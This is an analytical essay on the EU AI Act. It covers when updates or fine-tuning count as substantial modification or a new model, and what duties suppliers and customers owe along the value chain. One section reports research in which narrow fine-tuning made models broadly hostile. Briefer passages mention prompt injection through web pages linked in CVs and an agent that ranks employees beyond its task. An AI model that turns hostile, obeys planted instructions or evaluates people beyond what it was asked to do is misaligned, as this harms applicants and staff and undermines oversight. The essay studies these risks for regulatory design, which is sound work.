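Officials asked whether the models were too dangerous for the public, or for foreigners, to have at all, not whether they were suitable for a stated use such as ranking applicants or reading scans. For cyberattacks, that is a reasonable question to ask about a model, and the government has some advantages over M in answering it. It does not profit from the release, and it knows about threats that a company may not.

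The procedure has been much harder to defend. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A developer therefore can't know in advance what its model has to pass, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

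That is a particular worry in Anthropic's case, because it was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the dispute, more than the model, explains the withdrawal. It notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but calls the present system arbitrary. RANE adds that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors.

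Germany's transport authority can also stop every vehicle under a permit at once, but only on grounds set out in published rules. A government that controls the release of AI models could likewise publish its tests and thresholds, give reasons for each decision and let the company appeal. Some details of tests for cyberattacks would have to stay secret, but most of the criteria for failing a model could be published.

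Even under a fair procedure, removing a model stops harmless uses along with dangerous ones, and firms that have built on it must find a replacement quickly. If V's tool had run on Claude Fable 5, V would have been without its model for nineteen days in June. V could have switched to a competitor's model within hours, but the tool's stated error rates would no longer have applied.

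## When a modified system or model needs a new assessment

If V had to replace the model in its CV tool overnight, it would be relying on a declaration it had already signed to sell a product it had never assessed. V cannot repeat the whole assessment every time it corrects an on-screen label, but it also shouldn't rely for years on tests of a version that nobody uses any more. The AI Act treats a substantially modified high-risk system as a new system, which needs a new conformity assessment.

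### From rebuilt machines to updated software

The concept comes from physical products. As Schnurr explains, the Blue Guide treats a modified product as new if it meets three conditions:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the original risk assessment did not foresee this.
- The product poses a new kind of hazard, or a greater risk than before.
- Someone supplies the modified product to others or, where the law covers this too, puts it into service.

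Under the Blue Guide, replacing a kettle's worn heating element with a slightly better one counts as maintenance and does not create a new product. A firm that fits old kettles with elements twice as powerful and resells them has probably made a new product, because the cable and switch may overheat. Similarly, a software update that fixes a fault is usually maintenance, but one that adds an unforeseen function and a new risk is not.

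Article 3(23) of the AI Act sets two conditions: the change was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

The Blue Guide's test is whether the risk has gone up, while the Act's is only whether compliance "is affected". Read literally, the Act might therefore cover even an update that halved V's error rate. *Recital 128*, which the European Commission reprints, is broader still, covering changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it. The most sensible test for V is probably whether the evidence in its technical documentation still describes the product it sells.

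Under the Blue Guide, the firm responsible for a new assessment need not repeat tests of anything the change doesn't affect, but it must show that those parts are unaffected. If V changes the model, it must measure error rates again, but it can reuse its evidence that the override button works. Because V assesses its own tool, a new assessment requires little beyond the testing a careful vendor would do anyway. Whether a change requires a new assessment matters more for S, the maker of the stroke software, because a notified body may have to examine the new version before S can supply it to hospitals.

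### Changes that the provider planned

V can avoid repeated assessments by planning its updates before the tool goes on sale. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) expressly says that a change to the system and its performance is not substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the original assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The definition in Article 3(23) is broader, because it exempts any change foreseen or planned in the original assessment, whether or not the system learns by itself.

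V's plan might contain these rules:

- V may switch to a newer version of M's model, or retrain the scoring on recent applications.
- Before releasing any update, V runs it on the 1,000 sample CVs that experienced recruiters have judged.
- The update may put at most 7% of all suitable applicants in the bottom half, and at most 15% of suitable applicants with career breaks.
- If the update exceeds either limit, V keeps the old version or carries out a new assessment.

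A plan that contains only the sentence "V will update the model from time to time" should not be enough, because it doesn't specify how well the tool will perform after an update.

The FDA has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. For AI software, the FDA expects the plan to describe the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

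Suppose S wants to retrain its stroke software on scans from a new brand of scanner. Its plan could require at least 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 2,000 scans the developers have never seen. If the retrained version reaches both figures, S can release it. S cannot use the plan to make the software find brain tumours as well, because the device must keep its intended use.

Without a plan, a manufacturer of a cleared device needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA acknowledges in its guidance on software changes that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "significant" differently. With a plan, the two sides avoid this dispute by agreeing on figures beforehand.

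| | AI Act | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the plan before sale | V itself for the CV tool; a notified body where the law requires one | The FDA |
| What the plan covers | Changes to the system and its performance | Specific changes, the test method, and the benefits and risks |
| A change outside the plan | New assessment if the change is substantial | New application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |

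The important difference is in the top row. V could set its limit for applicants with career breaks at 25%, and no official would see that figure unless a market surveillance authority asked for the file. Article 13 gives R some protection by requiring V to describe planned changes in the instructions for use. R can read the plan before buying the tool and object to a limit of 25% or to a plan with no limits.

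Planning also faces a technical objection. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) wrote that they knew of no technique a provider could use to calculate in advance how far fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not state the Commission's position.

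V's plan can work despite their doubt, because V tests each version before any customer gets it and so doesn't have to predict what retraining will do. The objection is stronger for a tool that adjusts itself after every decision a recruiter makes, because the tool changes without a release that V could test first. V would have to collect the adjustments, test them overnight and block any version that failed.

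### Four changes to a hiring tool

In Schnurr's main example, the retailer starts using its entry-level hiring tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion. It feeds the tool performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of the candidates. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if it was not foreseen in the original assessment, because the purpose, the data and the functions all change.

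The new purpose alone would probably be enough to require a new assessment. Nobody has tested whether the tool treats an employee with three months of sick leave fairly, or whether the video feature scores people lower for a strong accent. If the feature inferred candidates' emotions, the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace would probably apply, and no assessment could then make the feature lawful.

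His other examples are harder, because the purpose stays the same.

The retailer periodically retrains the tool on the last twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but performance may shift between groups. Perhaps few people with career breaks applied last year, and the share of suitable applicants with career breaks whom the tool places in the bottom half rises from 15% to 19%. V's plan would then require either a return to the old version or a new assessment. Without a plan, the retailer would have to argue that 19% is still appropriate, and it may never have measured the figure.

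**Changing the weights.** The personnel department uses the vendor's settings to change how much each criterion counts and to lower the score needed for an interview. No code or training data changes. The vendor expected customers to use these settings but may not have assessed their effects. If the tool has five criteria with ten possible weights each, there are 100,000 combinations, too many for the vendor to check in depth against its sample. It can instead limit the range of each setting and test the extremes. A setting that doubled the weight of uninterrupted employment would deserve particular attention, or the vendor could leave it out.

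Lowering the score needed for an interview is less worrying because more people get one. It can still cause trouble if the store manager now has sixty interviews to do and starts choosing candidates by some quicker method.

**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Schnurr says the need for a new assessment depends on whether the original assessment anticipated such an update or the exemption for continued learning covers it. An unplanned replacement should normally count as a substantial modification, because the model does most of the CV comparison and nearly all of V's figures therefore describe the old one. The recital also suggests that a new operating system may count as a substantial modification, so a new model should too.

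A better average isn't enough to justify releasing an updated model, because the model may have become worse for some applicants. For example, the update might reduce the share of suitable applicants ranked in the bottom half from 6% to 4% overall but raise it from 15% to 18% for those with career breaks.

V might also try the new model on real applicants before releasing it, for example by sending it one CV in twenty. Schnurr notes that it is unclear whether such a trial counts as research or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It allows real-world testing of high-risk systems under separate rules, which include a testing plan, supervision by an authority and the informed consent of the people concerned. V can avoid most of these requirements by testing the new model on last year's CVs,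 because the results won't affect anyone's application.

The EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and Schnurr suggests that they list changes that do and don't count as substantial. He points to guidance on medical device software, which includes worked examples and a flowchart. He also likes the method of checking whether an update creates new ways to attack a product, which comes from the European Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. For example, if V's update let the tool open links in CVs, an applicant could hide instructions for the model on a web page, and V's earlier security tests would not cover that attack.

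Lists will help with changes that are almost always harmless or almost always serious, but less with retraining, because the same procedure may improve the tool one year and make it unfair the next. For such changes, the guidelines would be more useful if they specified which results a provider must compare.

### One update, four hospital systems

Schnurr's hospital example shows a different weakness in the definition. A hospital uses four high-risk systems from different vendors, and each has passed its own assessment:

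| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
|---|---|---|
| A | Estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before an operation | Nothing |
| B | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give | The risk rating from A |
| C | Warns nurses if a patient gets worse after the operation | The risk class from A, which sets how easily the alarm goes off |
| D | Helps allocate beds and decide when patients can go home | The warning score from C |

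The vendor of A releases an update that makes its risk scores more accurate for elderly patients. A change plan covers the update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores that B and C now receive have a slightly different meaning from the ones they were tested with.

Suppose A used to estimate an 81-year-old woman's risk of serious complications at 12% and now estimates it at 8%, and C classes patients above 10% as high-risk. Before the update, C would have alerted the nurses when her pulse passed 110, but now it alerts them only at 130. Her new score is more accurate, but C's vendor tested the higher limit on patients the old version of A rated low-risk, and most of them were younger. Many elderly patients take drugs that slow the heart, so her pulse may never reach 130 even if she is bleeding internally. D, which receives only a reassuring score from C, may then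 suggest giving her bed to someone else.

Each vendor complied with the law, since the vendor of A improved its product according to plan and the vendors of B, C and D changed nothing. The definition of substantial modification covers a change to a single AI system, but the danger here comes from the connection between the four systems.

One option is to treat the four systems as a single product, so that a change to A is also a change to the whole. The Blue Guide does something similar when a manufacturer sells several products to work together, because that manufacturer must then address the risks of using them together. Here, the hospital connected the systems itself, and no manufacturer sells the combination. Making the hospital reassess all four systems after each update would be a heavy burden, since it would have to do 24 assessments a year if each vendor released six updates.

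A narrower duty seems more practical. The hospital could keep a list of which systems use which scores, and require notice before any vendor changes the meaning of a score. It could then run C on last year's records with both the old and the new scores from A, and count how many patients who got worse would have had a warning with the old scores but not with the new ones. This would take some staff time but no new conformity assessment. The Act already requires vendors to analyse interactions with other AI systems, where relevant, when they monitor a product after sale, but the vendor of C can hardly analyse an update to A without being told about it.

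### Small changes that add up

Suppose V's 1,000 sample CVs include 200 from suitable applicants with career breaks. The tool's original version put 30 of these 200, or 15%, in the bottom half. V updates the tool every month, and each update pushes one more of them into the bottom half, which is too small a change for any engineer to hold back the release. After a year the tool puts 42 of the 200, or 21%, in the bottom half, although no single update looked substantial.

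Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules as far as possible, because providers might otherwise delay improvements to avoid a new assessment. He suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though the check's benefit would have to justify the extra work.

The case for such a check is good, but its usefulness depends largely on which versions V compares. Comparing each update with the previous one always shows a monthly difference of half a percentage point, whereas comparing it with the version in its original assessment reveals the drift within a few months. Article 3(23) arguably already requires comparison with the original version, because it refers to what the *initial* assessment foresaw. This adds almost no work, since the recruiters have to judge the sample CVs only once.

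Developers who see the same 1,000 CVs every month will gradually adjust the tool to them, and the results will overstate how well it performs on new applicants. V could keep half of the CVs from the developers and replace some of them each year. A yearly check could also cover changes that a fixed sample doesn't measure, such as changes in R's jobs or in how applicants write their CVs.

The law could require a new check only after a certain number of updates. An annual check would be reasonable for a tool that changes every month, but a waste of time for one that has not changed since the last check.

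### When a modified model counts as a new one

The same question arises for models, but Article 3(23) offers little guidance because M's model has no intended purpose or conformity assessment to compare a change with. The Act recognizes that a firm can create a new model by modifying an existing one but does not specify when a modification has this effect.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill the gap with different rules for M and for everyone else. Any change M makes to its model after the main training run starts, including fine-tuning after release, counts as part of the same model's life. M must keep its documents up to date, but it creates a new model only if it starts a new main training run. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with the consultation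 draft, the draft was stricter and would have let a developer's own modifications create a new model. Because M can change its model without legally creating a new one, V should not assume that the model will keep behaving the same way in V's tool.

Another firm that modifies M's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's main indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

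The Commission gives several reasons for this choice. A firm can estimate computation fairly easily. A modification that large will also have used a lot of new data, which authorities and customers may want to know about. The original developer could not have foreseen how such a modification would affect systemic risk. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more computation.

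For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

Operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. Suppose M used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters. The threshold is one third of that, or 10^25. V fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, roughly 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each:

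6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6 × 10^19 operations

The threshold is about 167,000 times this amount. V would need nearly 17 billion CVs to reach it.

If V cannot be expected to know how much computation M used and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes one third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model.

| What V knows about the original model | Threshold | V's fine-tuning is below it by a factor of |
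|---|---|---|
| Training took 3 × 10^25 operations | 10^25 | 167,000 |
| Amount unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 56,000 |
| Amount unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 560 |

The fallback can be much stricter than the normal rule. If a developer used 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model without systemic risk and kept that number secret, a modifier would face a threshold about 90 times lower than if the developer had published the figure.

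The one-third criterion is only an indicator. The guidelines require a judgement in each case, so a smaller modification with a drastic effect could in principle make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's list of common questions presents the criterion as firmer, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above one third. The guidelines state that few modifications may reach the threshold at present and describe it as mainly forward-looking.

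They also leave open whether several modifications count together, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The firm advises companies to keep a running total. This hardly matters for V, which could fine-tune every month for thousands of years without reaching the one-third threshold. But it does matter for a company that trains M's model further in two separate runs, each using 20% of the original computation. Neither run reaches the threshold alone, but their 40% total exceeds it. It makes sense to add them, because the final model is the same as if the company had done the work in one run.

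### What a small amount of fine-tuning can do

The criterion is based on the assumption that a model's behaviour changes roughly in line with the computation a firm uses to change it. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that this can be badly wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. Across the models they tested, the share reached as much as 50%.

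If each example were 500 tokens long, fine-tuning a 100-billion-parameter model this way would take about 2 × 10^18 operations, less than one five-millionth of M's threshold of 10^25.

For comparison, the researchers also used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. The model did not become broadly hostile. The two procedures used about the same computation but had very different effects, which is a problem for any criterion based on computation.

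Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips could have a similar effect. Up to 40% of answers were harmful, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers reported the same year that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples could largely restore normal behaviour.

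These researchers chose their data to provoke the problem, and ordinary CVs are much less likely to make a model hostile. But if they did, V would probably not notice, because it tests how the tool ranks people, not how it answers other questions. The hostility would matter if V later let the tool write to rejected applicants.

### Judging a model by its behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to compare what the original and the modified model actually do. They describe two ways of measuring the difference.

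The first measure, which they prefer for general-purpose models, is a *capability profile*. An evaluator gives both models tests of increasing difficulty in four broad areas and records the level each model reaches. The difference between the models is the sum of the changes in level, with increases and decreases both counted as positive. If the original scores 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 2.5, and the modified model scores 3.0, 3.5, 3.2 and 3.1, the difference is 0 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. If later changes continue in the same directions, the differences add up, so this measure suits a model that somebody modifies many times. It works less well if one update improves an ability and the next reduces it, because the two changes then cancel out.

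The other way is to compare the models' answers to individual questions. The study recommends a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than two unrelated models with the same accuracy. Suppose the original and the modified model each sort CVs into "suitable" and "unsuitable" and are right 80% of the time. Two unrelated models would both be right on 64% of CVs and both wrong on 4%, so they would be expected to agree on 68%. If the observed agreement is 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.69.

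The two models in this example are equally accurate, and a capability profile might show no difference between them, but one applicant in ten would get a different result. Comparing individual answers is therefore more useful for V, provided the questions are about CVs. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer profiles for general-purpose models because no practical set of questions could represent everything such a model can do.

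Neither measure would reliably have detected the change that Betley and colleagues found. A model can become much more willing to deceive people while remaining just as good at mathematics. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's *propensities* (what it tends to do) may change while its capabilities (what it can do) stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave this for later work, though it may be the most important part for safety.

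They also do not say how large a difference makes a model new, because they consider this a political and legal choice. A difference of 1.4 means little until somebody has measured many modified models and learned which differences matter. To find out, they propose experiments in which researchers would, for example, vary the amount of fine-tuning and record how much each model's profile changes. If the amount of computation predicts these changes well, regulators could keep using it as an easier substitute for testing.

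A single computation threshold for requiring a new assessment probably can't work for every kind of change, because adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. A firm might need an enormous training run to improve a model's chemistry skills, but far less training to remove those skills or to stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

The Commission's criterion still has a practical advantage because V can apply it in a minute, before spending any money, whereas it can test the model's behaviour only after fine-tuning. A firm that did not know until then whether it would have a provider's duties could not plan for them. The criterion is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must document a model, but a poor way to decide whether anyone should test it.

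For V's tool, the rules on high-risk systems make up for much of this weakness. V's fine-tuning is far too small to make V the provider of a model, but it may well be a substantial modification of the CV tool, because that definition depends on performance, not computation. The weakness remains for products that are not high-risk. A firm could fine-tune M's model on a few thousand conversations and sell it as a companion for lonely people. The fine-tuning would be far below the one-third threshold, and such companions are not on the list of high-risk uses. The law could require firms like this to ask the model a few hundred standard questions before and after fine-tuning, and to keep the answers. This would take perhaps a day and would probably have exposed the hostile answers in Betley's experiment.

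## How a customer becomes the provider and what the supplier must hand over

If R retrains V's CV tool on data from its own applicants and the change is a substantial modification, Article 25 of the AI Act makes R the provider of the changed system, because R made the change. R must then carry out the new conformity assessment, and V must help. Article 25 also requires suppliers such as M to agree in writing with firms like V on what help they will give them.

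*Article 25*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, marks the passages that legislators changed in July 2026. All of them concern the help that suppliers must give.

### Three ways to take over the provider's duties

R can become the provider without changing the software, just by putting its own name or trademark on V's tool, for instance to offer it to franchised shops as "R Recruit". Article 25 doesn't require a sale, so even adding R's logo to the login page might be enough. R and V can avoid this by agreeing in their contract that V keeps the provider's duties, an option Article 25 mentions only for rebranding.

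R also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification and the tool is still high-risk afterwards. Suppose R adapts the tool to rank employees for promotion. V is then no longer the provider of R's version, but remains the provider of the tool it sells to everyone else. If V had made the change itself, it would have to do the new assessment.

Under the remaining trigger, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. Medical device law similarly places the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes a device's purpose.

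A separate paragraph covers safety components of regulated products. Suppose a software firm develops a system that stops lift doors from closing on people. If a lift manufacturer sells the system with its lifts under its own name, the manufacturer is the provider, even if it wrote none of the software. The same is true if the manufacturer adds the system under its own name after selling the lift.

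In all these cases, the new provider takes on all the duties in Article 16 of the Act, including the quality management system, the technical documentation and the conformity assessment. A retail chain that employs recruiters and a few IT staff might need many months to meet them. It might also not realise that it has become a provider, since nobody has to tell it.

### A CV filter built on a chatbot

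Schnurr applies the rule on changed purposes to a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chatbot a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with a reason for each applicant. Although the company hasn't changed the chatbot's software, it is the provider of a high-risk system because it gave the chatbot a new purpose that is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

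V is a provider simply because it developed an AI system. There was no earlier system whose purpose it could change, because it built its tool on M's model, and a model is not an AI system.

The two products may look almost identical from outside. Both send CVs to M's servers and get scores back, possibly from the same model. But the company that started from the finished chatbot can claim M's help under Article 25(2), while V has to rely on a written agreement under Article 25(4). M could influence which rule applies by how it describes what it sells.

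### Recruiters with an office assistant

It is harder to tell when ordinary staff have changed a system's purpose. In Schnurr's example, recruiters use a general-purpose office assistant to summarise CVs and compare candidates.

Using a product outside its intended purpose can't always count as changing that purpose. If it did, everyone who misused a product would become its provider, and the Act's rules on foreseeable misuse would have little to cover. A sensible test would be whether the organisation has adopted the new use. A recruiter who pastes three CVs into the assistant has probably only misused it. If the head of personnel gives all 30 recruiters a prompt that compares candidates on five criteria, the company has given the assistant a new purpose. It is harder to decide when managers know what the recruiters are doing and say nothing.

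The new use must also be high-risk. The Act exempts preparatory work if the risk is low, and a company might argue that its summaries qualify. That exemption may be narrower than many providers expect, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation, a provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system, though in a simpler form than before. The exemption is unlikely to cover comparisons of candidates' skills and experience, because they look like profiling.

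A company that has become a provider in this way could assess the assistant for use in recruitment, buy a specialised tool such as V's, or tell its recruiters to stop using the assistant. Assessing somebody else's assistant would be by far the most expensive option. A strict reading of the rule would therefore mostly lead to fewer recruiters using assistants, with hardly any more assistants being tested.

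### Teachers who draft exams

In another of Schnurr's cases, university teachers use a general-purpose assistant to write assignments and exam questions from their course materials. The assistant also writes sample solutions, which the teachers use to grade students' answers by hand.

The Act's list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Writing a question doesn't evaluate anyone, so it should fall outside the list. Writing sample solutions is closer to evaluation, because a teacher may mark against them. If the solution to a question worth 10 marks out of 100 is wrong and the teacher doesn't notice, any of 300 students who answered correctly could lose 10 marks.

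Even so, the university has probably not become a provider. The teacher has not given the assistant any student's answers, and only has to check one solution once, which a teacher of the subject should know enough to do. The position changes if the teacher pastes in the students' answers and asks for a suggested mark. The assistant then evaluates individual people, and checking its work properly means reading all 300 answers.

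This suggests a rule of thumb for the Commission's guidelines. A general-purpose system would warrant scrutiny when it processes information about the specific people a decision concerns. CV summaries would meet that condition, but exam questions would not. The rule wouldn't settle every case, but a teacher could apply it without legal advice.

Schnurr is right to worry about a low threshold for becoming a provider. If using AI to draft an exam made a university a provider, thousands of schools would need quality management systems, and students would gain very little.

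### An agent that starts ranking people by itself

An agent might also begin a high-risk task that nobody gave it, and Schnurr asks who should then be responsible.

Whether the purpose is R's may depend on the request. Suppose a store manager at R tells an agent to fill the Saturday shift by Friday. The agent finds 60 applications in the shop's inbox, ranks them and invites five people. The manager never mentioned ranking, but filling a job requires choosing among the applicants, so it is fair to treat the purpose as R's.

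Now suppose the manager asks the agent to reduce overtime next month. The agent reads the staff's attendance records, decides which employees are unreliable and gives them fewer shifts. Allocating work based on individual behaviour is also on the high-risk list, but the manager had no reason to expect the agent to do that when asked to reduce overtime. Article 25 refers to a deployer or other third party who modifies the purpose, and it is hard to identify anyone who did so here.

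M is better placed to prevent the second case, because it can train the agent to ask for permission before evaluating people, and can do this for all its customers at once. R can prevent it only by denying the agent access to personnel files, which the agent may need for other work. The law could hold M responsible the first time the agent unexpectedly evaluates people, and R responsible if it finds out and lets this continue. The Act currently contains neither rule.

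Dividing the task among several agents would not help R, because the Commission's draft would treat the agents as one system, according to Pinsent Masons' *Guidelines support providers with ‘high-risk’ AI self-assessments*. It would still be unclear who the provider is.

### What the original provider must hand over

When a customer becomes the provider, the original provider has to cooperate closely with it and supply the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The original Act already required this. The European Parliament and Council added three specific items this summer, each owed where relevant:

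- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Suppose R has added the promotion feature to V's tool. V must now give R enough of its technical documentation to show how V tested the original ranking. R had no general right to see that documentation as an ordinary deployer, and gains this access because it modified the tool.

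A company that builds on M's chatbot may get less from M, because M never had to prepare high-risk documentation for a product that was not high-risk. Article 25 requires M to make documentation available, but it is unclear whether M must write documents it does not already have. Since the documentation must be *sufficient*, M should probably at least fill obvious gaps.

M must disclose a weakness only if it knows about it. For example, M must tell the company if it has found that its chatbot scores the same CV differently depending on its position in a batch, but it has nothing to disclose if it has never tested for this. Suppliers therefore have a slight incentive to test less, although M needs many of the same tests to keep its other customers.

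Targeted access might mean a version of the chatbot that M promises not to change for a month. To measure how the filter treats career breaks, the company might run 1,000 CVs, each with and without a break, and repeat each version five times because the answers vary. That takes 10,000 requests, and an unannounced update halfway through would make the comparison unreliable. This access doesn't include M's training data or the model's weights. Article 25 contains no rule on who pays for the requests.

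M also has to know that it owes someone help. Schnurr notes that a customer that modifies a system has no clear duty to notify the original provider, and that the provider may know little about how even a few customers use its product. Monitoring every use of a popular chatbot may be impossible. It would be easier to require the new provider to send M a short notice naming the high-risk use.

### The exemption for suppliers that rule out high-risk use

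M owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. Read literally, this exemption also cancels the rule that M stops being the provider of the changed system, because both are in the same paragraph. But the exemption ends by mentioning only the duties to cooperate and to hand over documentation, so legislators probably meant to cancel only those duties.

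The exemption gives M a strong reason to ban high-risk use. A consistent ban already keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk class. Under the exemption, a company that builds a CV filter despite the ban must assess it without M's help. M may lose a few customers that build high-risk products, but it saves the cost of supporting them and doesn't have to explain its product's weaknesses.

The exemption may mean that the duty covers almost no general-purpose chatbots. On the Commission's reading, a chatbot sold for every purpose is high-risk from the start, so no customer can turn it into a high-risk system. A chatbot whose provider consistently excludes high-risk uses is not high-risk, but that provider will usually have ruled out converting it into a high-risk system as well. The duty applies mainly where a provider says that its chatbot, as supplied, is not meant for hiring but leaves customers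 free to adapt it.

The duty is more likely to fall on makers of specialised software. Suppose a small firm sells a program that compares suppliers' bids, and a customer adapts it to compare CVs. The firm must provide documentation and access for testing, because it never thought of hiring and so never excluded that use. M owes nothing because it considered hiring and excluded it. This is hard to justify, since M knows far better that customers use its product on CVs and has far more staff to help them.

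Still, a supplier needs some way to stay out of markets it doesn't want. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk products if they consider the duties uncertain or excessive. That could delay useful products in areas such as medicine. A fair compromise would end the exemption only when a supplier keeps selling to a customer it knows has built a high-risk system.

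### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

V has a separate claim under Article 25(4), which doesn't depend on a change of purpose. The provider of a high-risk system and each third party whose product goes into it must agree in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider will get. This help must reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art and enable the provider to comply fully.

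The amended text names "AI model" among the things a third party may supply. The earlier text covered a model only if it counted as a component. Schnurr read the provision that way, but a developer could have disputed this reading. The European Parliament had wanted the change since the spring. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and to introduce penalties.

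The final regulation by the European Parliament and Council adds Articles 25(2) and 25(4) to the duties that carry fines. For a large company, these fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of the regulation's 47 recitals explains the changes to Article 25, so courts will have little help working out what legislators meant.

M and V both have a duty to reach a written agreement. If M refuses to sign anything beyond its standard terms, V may be in breach as well, though an authority would presumably blame M first. Standard terms can count as a written agreement, but only if they specify the help that V needs. Terms in which M excludes all liability and promises nothing would not be enough.

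There is an exception for free and open-source software. If V uses a free and open-source program to extract text from PDF files, the program's volunteer developers don't have to sign an agreement with V. The exception doesn't cover general-purpose models, so M would still need a written agreement with V even if it published its model under an open licence.

That fits badly with M's other duties. Unless such a model poses systemic risk, the Act doesn't require M to prepare documents for firms like V, yet Article 25(4) entitles V to the information it needs to comply. M also can't negotiate with everyone who downloads the model. M could publish a standard agreement alongside the licence, with its test results attached, and let high-risk providers accept the agreement online.

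In Schnurr's view, V can ask only for what it needs to meet a specific duty under the Act, and it can ask for more about a component that has more influence on the risk. M's model does most of the CV comparison, so V can ask about its errors in detail. The maker of the program that reads PDF files might only have to explain which files the program fails to read.

### If M has ruled out hiring

Suppose M's terms prohibit high-risk use, but a company builds a CV filter on M's chatbot and M continues to bill it. Article 25(2) exempts M from having to help the company. But the chatbot is also an AI system that a third party supplies for use in a high-risk system, so it falls under Article 25(4). That paragraph has no exemption for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use. Schnurr considers it unclear whether M still owes the company help.

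He wrote before the amendments became law, and the final text weakens M's position. Legislators rewrote both paragraphs in the same regulation. They kept the exemption in Article 25(2), which applies only to "this paragraph", and in Article 25(4) they kept the open-source exception without adding another. If they had wanted a ban on high-risk use to end both duties, they could easily have said so then.

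The argument for M is that it seems unfair for a customer to break M's terms and then demand M's help in doing so. Schnurr proposes letting suppliers rule out high-risk use under Article 25(4) as well, by a clear statement in their terms or contracts. The statement would not protect a supplier that has a contract concerning the high-risk system and whose behaviour shows that it knew about and accepted the use.

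The text may allow a similar result without a new exemption, because Article 25 does not require M to sell to anyone. If M discovers the CV filter and wants to stay out of recruitment, it can close the company's account. It then no longer supplies the system and has no terms to agree with the company. If it keeps selling to the company, Article 25(4) applies. This seems the better reading, though applicants and employers could be hurt if M closes an account without warning and the filter stops in the middle of a hiring round.

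### What V needs from M and R

V cannot complete its assessment using only its own records. Schnurr lists the facts that suppliers might share for the requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and monitoring. The table applies his lists to V's tool and adds the requirements he leaves for later work.

| Requirement | Facts V needs | Who holds them | What V can do if M refuses |
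|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risk management | Risks M has found, and what it did about them; how shops will use the ranking | M; R | Test for harm itself, and treat untested risks as present |
| Article 10: data | Origin, make-up and known gaps of the training data; quality of the sample CVs | M; V | Read M's public summary of training content, and test the finished tool for bias |
| Article 11: technical documentation | Model version and design; how V built it into the tool | M; V | Document what V can observe, and record M's refusal |
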